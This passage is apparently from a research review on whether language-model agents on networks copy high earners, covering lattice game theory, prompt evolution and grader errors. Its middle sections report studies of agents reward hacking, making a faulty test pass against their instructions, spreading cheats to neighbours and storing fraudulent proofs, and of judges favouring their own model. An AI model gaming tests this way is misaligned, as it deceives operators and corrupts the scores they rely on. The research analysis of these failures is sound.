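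GPT-4 agents also cooperated less as the rings became denser. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) reports that reinforcement-learning agents defect more on denser graphs. Limiting how many others each agent has to help looks like a safer way for an operator to support cooperation than choosing a particular type of graph.

### Observing without interacting

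The newest experiment, *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), varied only which agents could see each other's past moves, not which agents played together. A communication graph usually determines both. Ten copies of a Qwen 2.5 model played group games for 20 rounds, with all ten in every game. The links between agents never revealed payoffs.

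In a public goods game, the group earned the most when agents could not see each other's moves. With more links, the agents copied each other's low contributions. Ilami and Heydari confirmed from the logs that the earlier moves of an agent's neighbours helped predict how its own move would change. In five of the six games, agents shifted towards the moves they saw. In the sixth, where the group does best by spreading out, they shifted away from them.

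With the number of links fixed at 40, their arrangement also affected what groups earned. In all three games where private and group interests conflict, the worst arrangement was a "barbell", two tight communities joined by a bridge. Groups earned 13 to 33 per cent less under it than under the best arrangement. Ilami and Heydari say this reverses the usual expectation that clusters protect cooperators. They attribute it to the absence of selection, since their agents imitate whatever is common around them rather than whatever earns high payoffs.

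Clusters also could not help here because all ten agents were playing one game, so a community of contributors shared its gains equally with the free-riders at the other end of the barbell. The result is a useful warning that agents can spread bad habits by watching each other, but it does not test network reciprocity.

### Payoffs outside the lattice window

Comparing these experiments with the lattice models requires rescaling the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. The temptation then becomes (T − P) / (R − P), and the payoff for cooperating with a defector becomes (S − P) / (R − P). In a donation game, the temptation is 1 plus cost / (benefit − cost). *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) calls this fraction the dilemma strength.

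| Experiment | Temptation | Payoff for cooperating with a defector | Agents see neighbours' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, benefit 6 times cost | 1.20 | −0.20 | Yes |
| Han and colleagues, benefit 4 times cost | 1.33 | −0.33 | Yes |
| Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | 1.43 | 0 | Yes |
| Han and colleagues, benefit 2 times cost | 2 | −1 | Yes |
| Qiu | 2 | −0.5 | No |
| Fardnia and colleagues | 2 | −1 | No |

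Every experiment uses a temptation above 1.078, the highest at which cooperators can survive on the square lattice at any K. The temptation in the Aragón payoffs is more than five times as far above 1 as this limit is. The donation games are further from the limit than their temptations suggest, because a cooperator also loses points to each defector. The donation game closest to the limit has a dilemma strength of 0.20, while Hauert and Szabó's threshold at K = 0.1 corresponds to about 0.02.

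Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues write that theory predicts high cooperation with their payoffs, but that depends on the copying rule. Segovia-Martin notes that when players on a grid with eight neighbours each copy their best neighbour, compact blocks of cooperators at least three players wide resist invasion at temptations up to 8/3. Under the Fermi rule on the four-neighbour lattice, the same payoffs should wipe out cooperators at every noise level K. Llama 4's 29 per cent cooperation is therefore low for the best-neighbour rule but high for the Fermi rule.

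The cooperation in the lattice runs must therefore come from something the Fermi model leaves out, such as conditional cooperation or a habit acquired in training. The weak effect of fixed neighbours in those runs is also not evidence against the noise peak, because the model predicts no peak for them even with payoff noise.

The rings are no better suited to the purpose. With two neighbours per player, cooperators die out at every K. With four, Szabó and colleagues found that the population switches sharply from all cooperators to all defectors as the temptation rises. In the long run, this model would not produce the mixed populations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents.

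The heterogeneous network is more informative because the limit of 1.078 does not apply there and many copying models predict high cooperation. Llama 4 cooperated only 2 points more on it than on the lattice, and less than when its neighbours were shuffled. This is evidence against Llama 4 following the kind of copying rule those models assume, but it comes from only one language model, which believed it was playing with people.

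Only modest changes would bring the Aragón setup within the lattice window. If mutual cooperation still earned 7 units, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator would have to fall from 10 to less than about 7.55. On that scale, the payoff error that helped cooperation most in Perc's simulation has a standard deviation of about 1.4 units per neighbour.

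## Language-model populations that copy or inherit strategies

Language-model agents that choose every move themselves have shown little sign of copying neighbours who earn more, and the lattice mechanism depends on such copying. However, a designer can build in copying, and a strategy can spread from high earners through a population of language models in at least three ways.

Strategies can spread through a population of language-model agents in three ways. The first is a copying rule in the software. As in a lattice simulation, a program compares two agents' scores and decides whether one takes over the other's strategy, and the language model only carries the strategy out. The designer sets the choice noise K directly. The second way is to breed prompts. The operator replaces low scorers' prompts with reworded copies of high scorers' prompts, so an evaluator's mistakes affect which prompts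 survive. Third, an agent may read a neighbour's record and imitate it without any rule telling it to, in which case mistaken scores matter only if the agent responds to scores.

### A copying rule combined with a model's advice

*Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) combines the Fermi rule with a language model's recommendations. In its main experiments, 40 agents play against all their neighbours for 50 steps. Mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The graphs are a small-world network with six neighbours per agent on average, a scale-free network and a random network.

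Each agent has a propensity to cooperate, a number between 0 and 1. At every step, Llama 3.3 70B reads a summary of the agent's situation and recommends a move, with a stated confidence. In a second call, the model criticises the recommendation, and a fixed formula combines the two answers. The agent then cooperates with a probability that mixes its propensity and the recommendation. After the payoffs, the program moves the propensity an average of 15 per cent of the way towards a weighted mean of three targets.

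| Part of the update | Weight | Target for the agent's propensity |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi copying | 0.40 | Closer to the neighbours' average propensity the more they out-earned the agent |
| Own reward | 0.35 | High if the agent earned more than 2 per neighbour, low if it earned less |
| Model advice | 0.25 | Closer to the recommended move the more the agent trusts the model and the more confident the model is |

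The copying part uses the fraction

1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (neighbours' average payoff − own payoff))),

where κ is the selection intensity, the inverse of K. This is looser than copying in the lattice models, because an agent drifts towards the average of its neighbours instead of taking over one neighbour's strategy.

At step 30, a shock turns 15 per cent of the agents (six of them) into defectors by setting their propensities to zero.

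In a single run on the small-world network, cooperation peaked at 80 per cent. In a single run where the model's advice alone set the propensities, it peaked at 55 per cent. De Curtò and de Zarzà conclude that the evolutionary rules are essential, but over ten runs the peaks averaged 82 and 70 per cent respectively. Cooperation in the last ten steps averaged 60.8 and 59.6 per cent, which is not a statistically significant difference.

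The peak is also misleading, because chance alone can raise it above the average. Cooperation in the full system averaged 68 per cent before the shock. If 40 agents each cooperate with probability 0.68, the highest share in 30 steps is typically about 83 per cent. With the model alone, most agents' propensities to cooperate soon reached 0 or 1, so their moves stopped varying and the peak stayed near the average.

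The same problem affects their measure of responsiveness, the standard deviation of the cooperation rate. It was 0.061 for the full system and 0.006 for the model alone, but 40 agents choosing independently at random would produce about 0.077.

After the shock, cooperation in the full system fell to 45 per cent and later settled near 60. With the model alone, it fell from 55 to 50 per cent and rose to 52.5 within two steps. De Curtò and de Zarzà describe the model-only result as a lack of response, but it could equally be a fast recovery, since in that version each recommendation moves a propensity most of the way to its target in one step.

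### Which part sustains the cooperation

The copying rule seems to contribute very little. De Curtò and de Zarzà also tried several rules without a language model, on the small-world network with the same payoffs and shock. The table gives one run of each.

| Rule | Cooperation in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| Full system | 59.5% |
| Model advice alone | 52.5% |
| Fermi copying alone | 11.3% |
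| Moving towards neighbours' average propensity | 49.5% |
| The same, with more weight on high earners | 40.8% |
| Random moves | 49.3% |
| Q-learning | 72.8% |

Fermi copying alone nearly eliminated cooperation. This is expected with these payoffs, which match Axelrod's and are far outside the lattice window. Giving more weight to high earners also reduced cooperation, probably because most high earners were defectors.

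The own-reward part works in the opposite direction. Its target is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.8 × (payoff per neighbour − 2))),

which does not depend on the move the agent made. An agent that has just exploited cooperators and earned 5 per neighbour gets a target of 0.92, so successful defection makes it more cooperative. Ordinary reinforcement would instead strengthen the move that earned the payoff. Even an agent surrounded by defectors, defecting itself, gets a target of 0.31. This part of the update therefore prevents cooperation from dying out, whatever the graph or the language model.

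The model's advice matters mostly when agents pick their moves. With average trust and a confidence of 0.7, a recommendation to cooperate closes about a quarter of the gap between the agent's propensity to cooperate and certain cooperation at that stage, but only about 1 per cent per step through the update.

This would explain two of the published results. Raising the weight of the advice in the update from 0.05 to 0.45 changed final cooperation by less than 10 per cent. The agents' trust in the model also affects their moves, and raising average trust from 0.10 to 0.65 increased final cooperation from 49 to 83 per cent.

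A rough calculation shows how much these two parts can affect cooperation without copying. If all agents have the same propensity, moving towards the neighbours' average changes nothing. In that case, with average trust and a confidence of 0.7, cooperation would settle at about 76 per cent if the model always recommended cooperating and at about 30 per cent if it always recommended defecting.

In runs without a shock, cooperation settled at 74 to 78 per cent when the average starting propensity was 0.55 or higher, and at 35 to 40 per cent when it was 0.25 or lower. The calculation comes close to these published levels without including any copying, although it ignores differences between agents and assumes that the model's advice was nearly uniform in each case.

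The choice of model had a large effect. With either DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3 235B in place of Llama, final cooperation was only 33.8 per cent. More frequent recommendations to defect from these two models could alone account for the drop. The paper states that all four models it tested beat the best rule based on neighbours' propensities, but that rule reached 49.5 per cent, which is higher than the result for these two models.

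### Why selection intensity made no difference

De Curtò and de Zarzà varied the selection intensity κ from 0.5 to 4, and final cooperation changed by less than 1 per cent. On the lattice scale, this corresponds to K from 1 down to 0.125, a range that includes the best value for cooperation on the square lattice, 0.32. The result could therefore look like evidence against a peak in cooperation at intermediate noise.

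It is not, partly because the payoffs are far outside the lattice window and partly because copying has little influence in this system. The copying rule also stayed close to all-or-nothing throughout the sweep, because agents compare payoffs summed over about six neighbours. When 60 per cent of agents cooperate, a typical cooperator earns 10.8, a typical defector 20.4, and the average is 14.6. The next table gives the copying fraction for each type of agent when its neighbours earn that average.

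| Selection intensity κ | Cooperator earning 10.8 | Defector earning 20.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| 2 | nearly 1 | nearly 0 |
| 4 | nearly 1 | nearly 0 |

The program computed payoffs exactly, with no added errors, but they still did not reliably show which propensity was better. If agents' moves follow their propensities, an agent with a propensity of 0.65 would earn on average about 1 point less than one with 0.55. The random choice of a single move gives an agent's payoff a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. An agent with a high propensity may therefore outscore its neighbours because it happened to defect in that step. De Curtò and de Zarzà did not vary this randomness separately, so its effect on cooperation is unknown.

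Sampling temperature also made almost no difference to final cooperation, which stayed between 59.8 and 60.5 per cent at temperatures from 0 to 0.8. This is unsurprising, since temperature can only change the model's advice, and the scores that agents compare remain exact. The four runs also shared a random seed, which may have made their results more alike.

The comparison of graphs is not much help either. Shortly before the shock, cooperation was about 68 per cent on all three networks. It ended at 59.5 per cent on the small-world network, 54.8 on the random one and 46.0 on the scale-free one. De Curtò and de Zarzà attribute the small-world result to clusters that protect cooperators, but that protection should also have raised cooperation there before the shock. They ran the scale-free and random graphs only once each, and had no control in which agents got new neighbours every step.

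### Other designs that use the Fermi rule

Copying can also spread rules for punishing defectors. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, had eight Llama 3 70B agents eat in two groups of four and split the bill. Ordering the cheap meal counted as cooperation and ordering the expensive one as defection. Each agent's prompt contained one of four strategies:

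- Always cooperate and never punish.
- Always cooperate and punish defectors.
- Always cooperate, and punish both defectors and those who fail to punish.
- Defect until punished, then cooperate.

After each meal, the software compared every agent with another agent chosen at random from either group and applied the Fermi rule, with the selection intensity fixed at 1. When the researchers let the model decide the size of the punishment, the strategy of defecting until punished took over. When punishment reduced the punished agent's payoff by three or six times as much as the punisher's, that strategy died out.

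The agents followed their assigned strategies in every choice of meal, and the software decided who copied whom. The experiment therefore shows that language models can reliably carry out strategies spread by a Fermi rule, but not that they would choose to copy high earners. It also cannot test the noise prediction, because no graph limited who could copy whom, and the researchers varied neither the selection intensity nor any error in the payoffs. Each of the six conditions ran only once, for ten meals, and chance has a large effect among eight agents.

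*Reputation-driven Cooperation in Lattice-based Decentralized Federated Learning through Evolutionary Game Theory* (Huynh, Vinh and colleagues, 2026) uses a square lattice but no language models. In decentralised federated learning, devices train a model together by exchanging its parameters with their neighbours, without a central server. A defector uses its neighbours' improvements and does not share its own. The simulation's 2,500 nodes each have four neighbours and update their strategies by the Fermi rule.

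Cooperation fell below 5 per cent without a reputation system and approached 100 per cent with one. Neither result is evidence for or against the noise peak, because both depend on changes to the payoffs. As training converges, the gains in accuracy shrink until they no longer cover the costs of training and communication. Mutual cooperation then yields less than mutual defection, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The reputation system rewards cooperators until cooperating yields more than defecting.

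Huynh and colleagues fixed the selection intensity at 0.3 and did not vary the errors in measured accuracy gains. The payoffs depend on these gains, and in a real network the measurements would contain errors. The model also assumes that the nodes follow the Fermi rule. A designer who writes the software for every device can ensure this, but the owners of independent devices may follow other rules.

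### Prompts that replicate and mutate

Suzuki and Arita (2023), in *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, treated short personality descriptions as genes. Descriptions that earned higher average payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma left more copies, and a language model altered some copies to make them slightly more cooperative or selfish. Cooperative and selfish personalities repeatedly invaded the population. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024) followed descriptions of about ten words over 40 generations and found that similar starting pools led to quite different outcomes.

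New agents can also write their own strategies after reading successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. The richer half survived each generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies in their prompts before writing their own. Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet developed increasingly elaborate ways of punishing free-riders, while GPT-4o became less trusting.

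Agents in that experiment never met the same partner twice, so cooperation relied on reputation rather than on clusters of neighbours. Survival depended on exact payoff totals, with no errors added. Willis, Zhao and Leibo (2026) also let strategies spread by imitation of high earners, and larger groups ended up mostly selfish.

The study closest to the lattice models is *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, from the machine-learning conference ICML. It places 50 GPT-4o agents on several kinds of graph, where they play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their strategies are English, French or Hindi prompts that replicate and mutate over 100 generations.

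Cooperation persisted in every language and on every graph. It was highest on scale-free networks. It fluctuated widely on the complete graph, where every agent is linked to every other, and on the star, where all links go through one agent. French prompts gave the most volatile results, and populations with Hindi prompts drifted towards defection.

More cooperative agents had higher fitness on most graphs, but not on the complete graph or the star. Network reciprocity would produce this pattern, since agents can't form separate clusters on those two graphs. But the game is repeated, so an agent can also follow a prompt to retaliate against defectors, and retaliation can make cooperation advantageous without clusters. Shuffling the partners would help separate these explanations.

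The abstract lists graph and language as the varied conditions and does not mention payoff errors. The study is therefore relevant to whether cooperation can persist when prompts spread across a network, but it doesn't show whether noisier scores would help or hurt cooperation.

The model that mutates prompts by rewording them may also push them in a particular direction. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a control for this. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents answered arithmetic questions without knowing the payment rule, and reworded copies of successful agents' prompts replaced those of agents that went bankrupt. Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in a market that fined wrong answers, and fell from 37 to 10 per cent in one that charged for each token of output.

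In the control, the program removed agents and picked parents at random. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant, but it is large enough to suggest that rewording alone can change behaviour. Rewording could also change cooperation among the GPT-4o agents, and a bias in the rewording that differed between languages might explain why the Hindi prompts drifted towards defection.

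Random replacement is also the limiting case of payoff noise, where errors are so large that scores have no effect on who gets copied. A test of the noise peak would need several levels of error between exact scores and this extreme. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test intermediate levels, and their study did not include a graph or a social dilemma.

Their family trees also show how quickly a small population can lose variety. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. Even with random replacement, an average of fewer than seven of the 20 founding lines survived. A small team of agents that inherit prompts could therefore lose the cooperative ones within a few dozen rounds, after which only mutation could bring them back.

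### Imitation without a copying rule

The most direct evidence on whether language models copy high earners without being told to comes from a search task. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) placed 16 agents running gpt-oss-120b on fixed graphs, where each agent had three neighbours. In each of 15 rounds, every agent picked a point on a grid with hidden payoffs between 0 and 100. Each agent's prompt listed all earlier choices and payoffs, both its own and its neighbours', and included an instruction to maximise its total payoff.

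He and colleagues found that the agents' copying was "largely positional rather than payoff-conditional", meaning that it depended more on where the neighbours had searched than on what they had earned. This is stronger evidence against payoff-based copying than the low cooperation in the dilemma experiments. An agent in a dilemma might ignore a successful defector because it prefers to cooperate, but in this task nobody loses when an agent copies a better point. Programs that used the same information to estimate the payoffs of untried points earned more than the language models.

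*From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) also finds that language models make poor use of their peers. A simple algorithm learned better when it could observe others, but none of the language models did. The models could revise copied skills and pass them on, so their difficulty was in deciding when and whom to copy.

Models' stated preferences among imitation rules are only weak evidence of how they would imitate. In *When groups attract* (2026), models from six families chose between pairs of these rules. On average, they slightly preferred a rule that combines individual- and group-based imitation to one that uses either alone.

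All these results come from tasks with exact payoffs or from stated preferences. An experimenter could easily adapt the search task to test noisy evaluation by altering the payoffs, which appear in the prompt as numbers. If agents kept choosing the same points when their neighbours' payoffs contained errors, those errors could not affect cooperation by changing whom agents copy. An operator who wanted the lattice effect would then have to put the copying rule in the software.

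## Large agent teams and open platforms

When He and colleagues' agents copied their neighbours, they were influenced more by where those neighbours had searched than by what they had earned. Larger and less controlled settings offer further evidence on this, because agents there read each other's work and sometimes see how a grader judged it. These settings also show what real feedback is like, which matters because the lattice prediction depends on feedback errors being independent and unbiased.

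### A cheat in a network of 256 agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments used six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

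The largest experiment placed 256 agents at a time on a triangular lattice, or on a graph with the same links reshuffled. Each agent had six neighbours and saw the code those neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 others always submitted honest code, and the remaining 191 could choose whether to cheat. They were not told whether a neighbour's code had passed, but they could run the visible tests themselves.

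On one problem, cheating rose from 11 per cent of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the evidence that cheating spread through the networks comes from a single programming problem.

The gap between 44 and 2 per cent may also overstate the influence of neighbours, since Vaid did not randomly assign which agents had cheating neighbours. In the first round after the planted cheat, about 21 of 191 agents per network (11 per cent) cheated, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the early cheaters cannot have copied it. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test was enough to raise cheating from 0 to 14 per cent.

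Vaid's smaller experiments are better evidence of influence, because they varied what each agent saw. The table combines results from three of them, all of which used GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, rejected by an AI reviewer in all but one of 172 cases | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted at first but reversed after an audit, with the teammate penalised | 68% |
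| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 96% |

### Copying a penalised teammate

Under the Fermi rule, the probability that a player copies a lower-earning neighbour is below one half at any level of choice noise, K. Yet 68 per cent of agents cheated after reading that the teammate who cheated was penalised. If the penalty counts as a lower payoff, the rule cannot produce that figure for any value of K.

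The agents had other reasons to use the cheat. Their honest programs failed the faulty test, and Vaid points out that they could see a working method in the teammate's code. Some may have expected to escape the audit. Approval also made a large difference, so these agents did respond to feedback.

The agents in the networks also did not copy indiscriminately. One planted agent always cheated and 64 never did, so if the other agents had each copied a random neighbour, cheating would have moved towards about 1 in 65. It reached 30 per cent, presumably because agents could see the cheat pass the test and some found it without help.

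In one experiment, 44 per cent of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheats, 96 per cent when it contained one, and 100 per cent when it contained three. The sharp increase after a single accepted cheat looks more like copying the best neighbour than comparing scores with a random one, and it makes occasional grading mistakes more harmful. If a grader wrongly accepts one cheat in ten, an agent with six cheating neighbours has a 47 per cent chance of seeing at least one accepted cheat.

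Results also depended on the model. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Models may rank differently in other settings, since Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, also found that cheating could steer tasks towards the agents that cheated, and that cheats could survive when the system selected among candidate solutions. In such a system, a grader's mistakes can affect which behaviour spreads even if no agent looks at a score. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar problem in a team of research agents, where a shared library automatically stored every proof the checker accepted, including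 fraudulent ones.

It is unclear how strongly such behaviour spreads outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents in one incident probably found the message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. They may therefore have been unusually easy to influence.

### Why cheating is not defecting

Cheating on a test differs from defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where an agent gains at its neighbour's expense. The cheating agent deceives the operator and takes nothing from its neighbours, so its score does not depend on what they do.

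This removes the mechanism that protects cooperators on a lattice. Defectors surrounded by defectors earn nothing, but an agent that cheats passes the test just as well when all its neighbours cheat. Honest agents therefore gain no payoff advantage from clustering. If agents copied by score and cheating always scored higher, noise could only slow its spread. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 26 per cent of agents on the clustered graph and 34 per cent on the reshuffled one, but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

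Honest agents could defend themselves by sending messages, which lattice players cannot do. When they warned their neighbours that the test was faulty, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 per cent instead of 30.

In some teams, the same act is both cheating and defecting. For example, an agent that is meant to check a neighbour's work might report a check it never made, which deceives the evaluator and withholds help from the neighbour. If the evaluator believes the report, this error increases the temptation to defect.

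### Notes on a public wiki

In 2026, thousands of AI agents taking timed tests began leaving notes for each other on a small public wiki. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed what they wrote in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. Most agents were active for only a couple of hours and remembered nothing afterwards, so those that left answers for later agents could expect little in return. They helped each other cheat even though they had no lasting neighbours.

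De Marzo and colleagues studied how 1,201 accounts chose a page to write on, a username and the wording of their messages. In all three cases, the chance of choosing an option was close to that option's share of what the agent could see at the time. For example, a page that made up a fifth of the list of recent edits received about a fifth of the choices.

A page's visibility mattered much more than its popularity. Among pages with similar numbers of earlier authors, a page with ten lines in the list was about eight times as likely to attract an agent as a page with one line. Among equally visible pages, a few earlier authors roughly doubled the chance of attracting an agent, but more made no further difference.

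The Fermi rule gives the same proportional pattern when K is so large that payoffs no longer matter. If agents chose between cooperation and defection this way, noise in the evaluator would not affect them, and cooperation would drift at random.

But the Fermi rule also gives proportional copying at any K when the options have equal payoffs, and an agent had almost no reason to prefer "R4" or "#4" as a label for the fourth question. The names and wording therefore do not show how these agents would copy if one option had a higher payoff. De Marzo and colleagues also had a log of what was available to agents but not of what they read, and an agent could appear under more than one name.

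### Votes on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site, similar to Reddit, where the users are AI agents that post, comment and vote. Votes are a kind of noisy feedback, so researchers can use the site to study whether agents respond to such feedback.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) divided each agent's posts into consecutive blocks of, for example, ten. It took the 30 per cent of posts with the highest scores and the 30 per cent with the lowest, and measured whether the next block moved closer in meaning to the high-scoring posts. The next block did not move closer, and shuffling the scores at random gave almost the same results. Agents' later posts also did not move closer to the posts they had commented on.

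In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) concluded from data on 148,000 agents that the agents respond strongly to social rewards. Popular agents posted more after their most upvoted post. Among 9,214 agents with a usable self-description, 71 per cent wrote posts that matched it less well after that post.

This evidence is weaker, because Feng and colleagues did not compare it with shuffled votes. If votes had no effect and an agent's top post fell at a random point in its history, about half its posts would come afterwards. The actual share was about 60 per cent for the most popular agents and fell to about 35 per cent for less popular ones. Agents in general also drifted away from their self-descriptions over their first week, so some of the later drift would probably have happened without upvotes.

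The shuffled test also has a weakness. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Attraction, Not Adaptation* that the median post score over 100 days was zero. If many posts in a block have the same score, splitting them into high and low scorers is largely arbitrary, and the result will resemble the shuffled one even if agents do respond to clear differences in votes.

Votes on comments were rarer still. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found that 97.3 per cent of comments received no upvotes and only 1,084 of 6.7 million received a downvote. They trace much of the agents' behaviour to a checklist that each agent downloads from the site, by default every 30 minutes. Agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts until upvoting became a step in the checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues also report that the agents had no persistent memory between sessions,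 which would make it hard to learn from votes. An operator's agents may behave differently if they keep a record of their scores.

Moltbook also shows how neighbours can come to resemble each other without copying. Li, Han and colleagues studied 42 communities and found that posts within many of them became more alike, but the posts of long-staying agents did not. Newcomers' first posts already resembled those of the community they joined more than those of a randomly chosen alternative community. Agents whose posts fitted in stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks on average compared with 3.4. Agents on a fixed graph cannot sort themselves this way, but in a team that lets agents choose partners, clusters of similar agents would be poor evidence of imitation.

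None of these studies measured whether agents accept a loss to help others. Human influence also complicates the evidence. According to Feng and colleagues, *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that people had started many of the platform's viral phenomena.

### How automated graders go wrong

The best data on grading errors come from the training of language models, where a program or another model scores each answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such graders. Behaviour that scores well becomes more common both in training, which changes a model's weights, and among the agents here, which keep fixed weights and copy each other.

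For a grader that passes or fails each answer, let FP be the share of wrong answers it passes and FN the share of correct answers it fails. If the errors are otherwise random, the average difference in score between a correct and a wrong answer shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − FP − FN.

On one set of mathematics problems, a grader based on fixed rules had an FN of 10.4 per cent and no false passes, so J was about 0.90. A language model grading the same problems had an FP of 33.6 per cent and an FN of 16.2 per cent, so J was about 0.50.

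These errors change average payoffs, unlike the payoff noise in most lattice models. Suppose a neighbour's help turns failing work into correct work, and the operator measures the cost of helping exactly. With J at 0.50, the grader records only half the benefit. Help worth 60 times its cost is then recorded as worth 30 times its cost, below the 48 that cooperators need on the square lattice at K = 0.1. The errors also raise the effective K, which may lower that threshold, so only a simulation could give the net effect.

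Systematic errors are often worse than random ones. In one study in the survey, flipping the scores for 40 per cent of training questions lowered a model's final accuracy only from 75.9 to 72.0 per cent. In another, a grader wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent because the model learned to use the word. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that systematic errors can delay learning, halt it or make it collapse, depending on their type. In Gupta and Joshi's account, the model did not learn to exploit the false reward for a trigger when that reward appeared only half the time.

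Real errors often follow patterns. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes noise in practice as often "systematic and ambiguous". *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how much adding harmless padding to answers biased language-model judges. The bias was 0.547 for a very small model and still about 0.13 for a stronger one.

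Judges may also favour answers from their own model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions, and each judge placed its own answer an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Such results call for caution, because *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference to judges being unsure on hard questions.

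Even a small preference of this kind could matter in a team that mixes language models. Agents that share the evaluator's model would keep receiving inflated scores, much like the permanently high-ranking players in Perc and Szolnoki's model. If all the agents use the same model, the preference cancels when they compare scores.

People can also introduce errors on purpose. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found weaknesses in a public registry of reputations for AI agents, including manipulated feedback and apparently fake identities.

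### A worked example of a biased evaluator

The example team is again on the square lattice with b = 1.05, and its evaluator gives 100 points to a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours. Defectors skip their checks, which gives them time to write longer reports. The evaluator scores long reports higher, so it overrates every defector by 2.6 points.

1. On the lattice scale, 100 points equal a total payoff of 4. The bias is therefore 0.104 in total, or 0.026 per neighbour.
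2. A defector now appears to earn 1.076 from a cooperator and 0.026 from another defector. Cooperators still appear to earn 1 from each other and 0 from a defector.
3. Rescaling the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0 gives a temptation of 1.05 / 0.974 = 1.078. Cooperating with a defector now yields −0.027.
4. That is already the limit for this lattice at any K, and the negative payoff makes survival harder still. Cooperators therefore die out at every noise level.

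The bias is much smaller than the random error that helped cooperators most in Perc's simulation, which has a standard deviation of 10 points on this scale. But averaging repeated scores reduces only the random part, even if the random errors are independent:

| Scores averaged | Random error (standard deviation) | Bias towards defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 2.6 points |
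| 100 | 1.0 point | 2.6 points |

A bias in the other direction could produce cooperation that looks like an effect of noise. If the evaluator overrated cooperators by 5 points, a defector would appear to earn no more from a cooperator than cooperators earn from each other, which would remove the temptation to exploit cooperators.

Random errors can also bias scores if the scale has a lower limit. When a true score is 0 and the error has a standard deviation of 10 points, replacing negative scores with 0 raises the average recorded score to about 4. This would help cooperators and defectors whose neighbors all defect, since both earn nothing in the weak dilemma. Experimenters who add noise to scores should therefore allow negative values.

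### Errors that judges and agents share

Using several judges does not make their errors independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

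Kohli measured the average correlation φ between two judges' errors and calculated how many independent votes k judges are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the nine judges' votes are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. Asking the same model repeatedly can be even less useful. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes from Qwen3 models, and at 0.95, ten votes are equivalent to 1.05 independent votes.

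Unlike averaging independent scores, averaging the scores of similar judges leaves most of the noise in place, which favours the lattice prediction. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes the less favourable point that pooling judges does not remove biases they share.

For copying, however, errors that two neighbours' scores share cancel out, as noted earlier. Let c be the correlation between the errors in the two scores. The earlier approximation for the effective K then becomes

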